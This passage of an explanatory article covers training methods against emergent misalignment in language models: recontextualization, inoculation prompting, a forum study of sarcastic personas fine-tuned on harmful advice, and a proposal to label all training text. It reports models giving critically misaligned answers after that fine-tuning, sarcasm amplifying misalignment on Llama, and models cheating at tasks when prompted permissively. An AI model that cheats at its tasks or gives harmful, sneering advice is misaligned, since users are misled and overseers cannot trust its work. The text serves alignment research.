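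Recontextualization, a related method from Azarbal and colleagues, uses one prompt to generate replies and another to train on them. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first writes replies under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. It then trains on those replies as if it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour, so it learns to behave well even when misbehaviour is allowed.

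The formula for $k$ shows why this could also help in ordinary use. Suppose the model cheats at a level of 50 under the permissive prompt, and the replies written under the strict prompt contain cheating at a level of 20. Training then lowers cheating under the permissive prompt by 30. If $k$ is 0.8, it would also lower cheating without the prompt by 24, provided that level was at least 24 to begin with. Inoculation, by contrast, is mostly meant to keep the trait from increasing.

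### A sarcastic persona and bad advice

A sarcastic mode could have harmful side effects if the model associates sarcasm with contempt. *Context Awareness*, an informal forum study, tested the eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues trained into Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned each persona further on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, then asked the resulting models eight general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

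The misaligned answers therefore came after a second round of training on harmful data. The study doesn't show that a sarcastic persona alone causes them.

Each persona gave 1,200 answers, 50 to each question after each of the three kinds of training. GPT-4.1 mini scored them from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a score of 30 or less as critically misaligned. Qwen without a persona had a rate of 7.0 percent, or 84 answers. All eleven personas had lower rates, including the sarcastic one. The humorous persona had the lowest, at 4.4 percent, and even a persona trained to be misaligned had a rate of 6.0 percent.

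On Llama, most personas also gave protection, but the post says sarcasm "catastrophically amplifies" misalignment. Llama's worst answers were often repetitive and sneering, with openings like "Oh yes", while many of Qwen's weren't sarcastic at all.

The persona trained to be misaligned gave only about 12 fewer critical answers than Qwen without a persona, which could be chance. One language model did all the scoring, and it may mistake a cruel joke for a sincere opinion or the reverse. The post is also inconsistent about its training data. According to one passage, every persona trained on insecure code, but the results section describes separate training on each kind of advice, which fits the reported figures better.

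The researchers also still planned to test a neutral persona and ordinary extra fine-tuning for comparison. Without those comparisons, it isn't clear that having a character protected Qwen.

A reader commenting on *Context Awareness* suggests one explanation for the result on Llama. Someone who recommends an obviously terrible investment may be joking, so a model could interpret bad advice in its training data as sarcasm. The commenter cites the study of persona features by Wang and colleagues, which looked for patterns of internal activity that cause emergent misalignment. According to the commenter, four of the top five patterns were related to sarcasm, and they grew most when the advice was blatantly bad.

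If that is right, harmful advice could strengthen something a sarcastic model already has. But that would not explain why the sarcastic Qwen model was safer than the ordinary one. The effect may depend on the kind of sarcasm each model learned, since dry irony and open contempt can look similar in a short reply.

The study didn't put the sarcasm behind a control token, so the results don't show whether a token would confine the damage to the sarcastic mode. A developer could test this by taking a model with helpful and sarcastic tokens, fine-tuning it on bad advice, and then asking it the same general questions under each token and with neither. Training examples could also separate ironic wording from contempt for the user.

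### Labelling all training text

A forum proposal, *Inoculate Everything*, would extend inoculation to every stage of training. Each web page would carry a note about its source and reliability, and each reinforcement learning task would carry a warning about possible flaws in its reward. A reserved token would separate the note from the text. The aim is for the model to learn what bad behaviour looks like without treating it as its own.

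The proposal has no experiments of its own, but Korbak and colleagues' success with "good" and "bad" tokens gives it some indirect support. Labeling harmless data may also do little damage. When Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompts on data without the flaw, they found no significant loss on the main tasks, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

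Putting the same sentence in front of every text would teach the model very little, because it would not distinguish one text from another. The proposal therefore recommends richer, more varied notes. It also mentions a reply from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which reportedly finds that inoculation works better and leaks less when reliable labels identify the bad examples. Such labels are hard to get for a whole pretraining dataset, and a wrong label could teach the model that harmful text is acceptable.

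Conditional misalignment is a bigger problem for the proposal. A model doesn't write its own pretraining text, so the proposal is closer to the experiments in which inoculation left the strongest triggers. A reserved separator would stop users from typing the exact marker, but they could still write a prompt that resembles one of the notes. In some experiments, even harmless prompts brought back the trait.

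The proposal also acknowledges that frequency could matter more than the label. If most examples of a certain programming task involve cheating, the model may learn to cheat whenever it sees that task, regardless of the note. The proposal suggests including at least a few honest solutions for every kind of task. These might help as the French examples did, by showing the model what to do when the instruction is absent.
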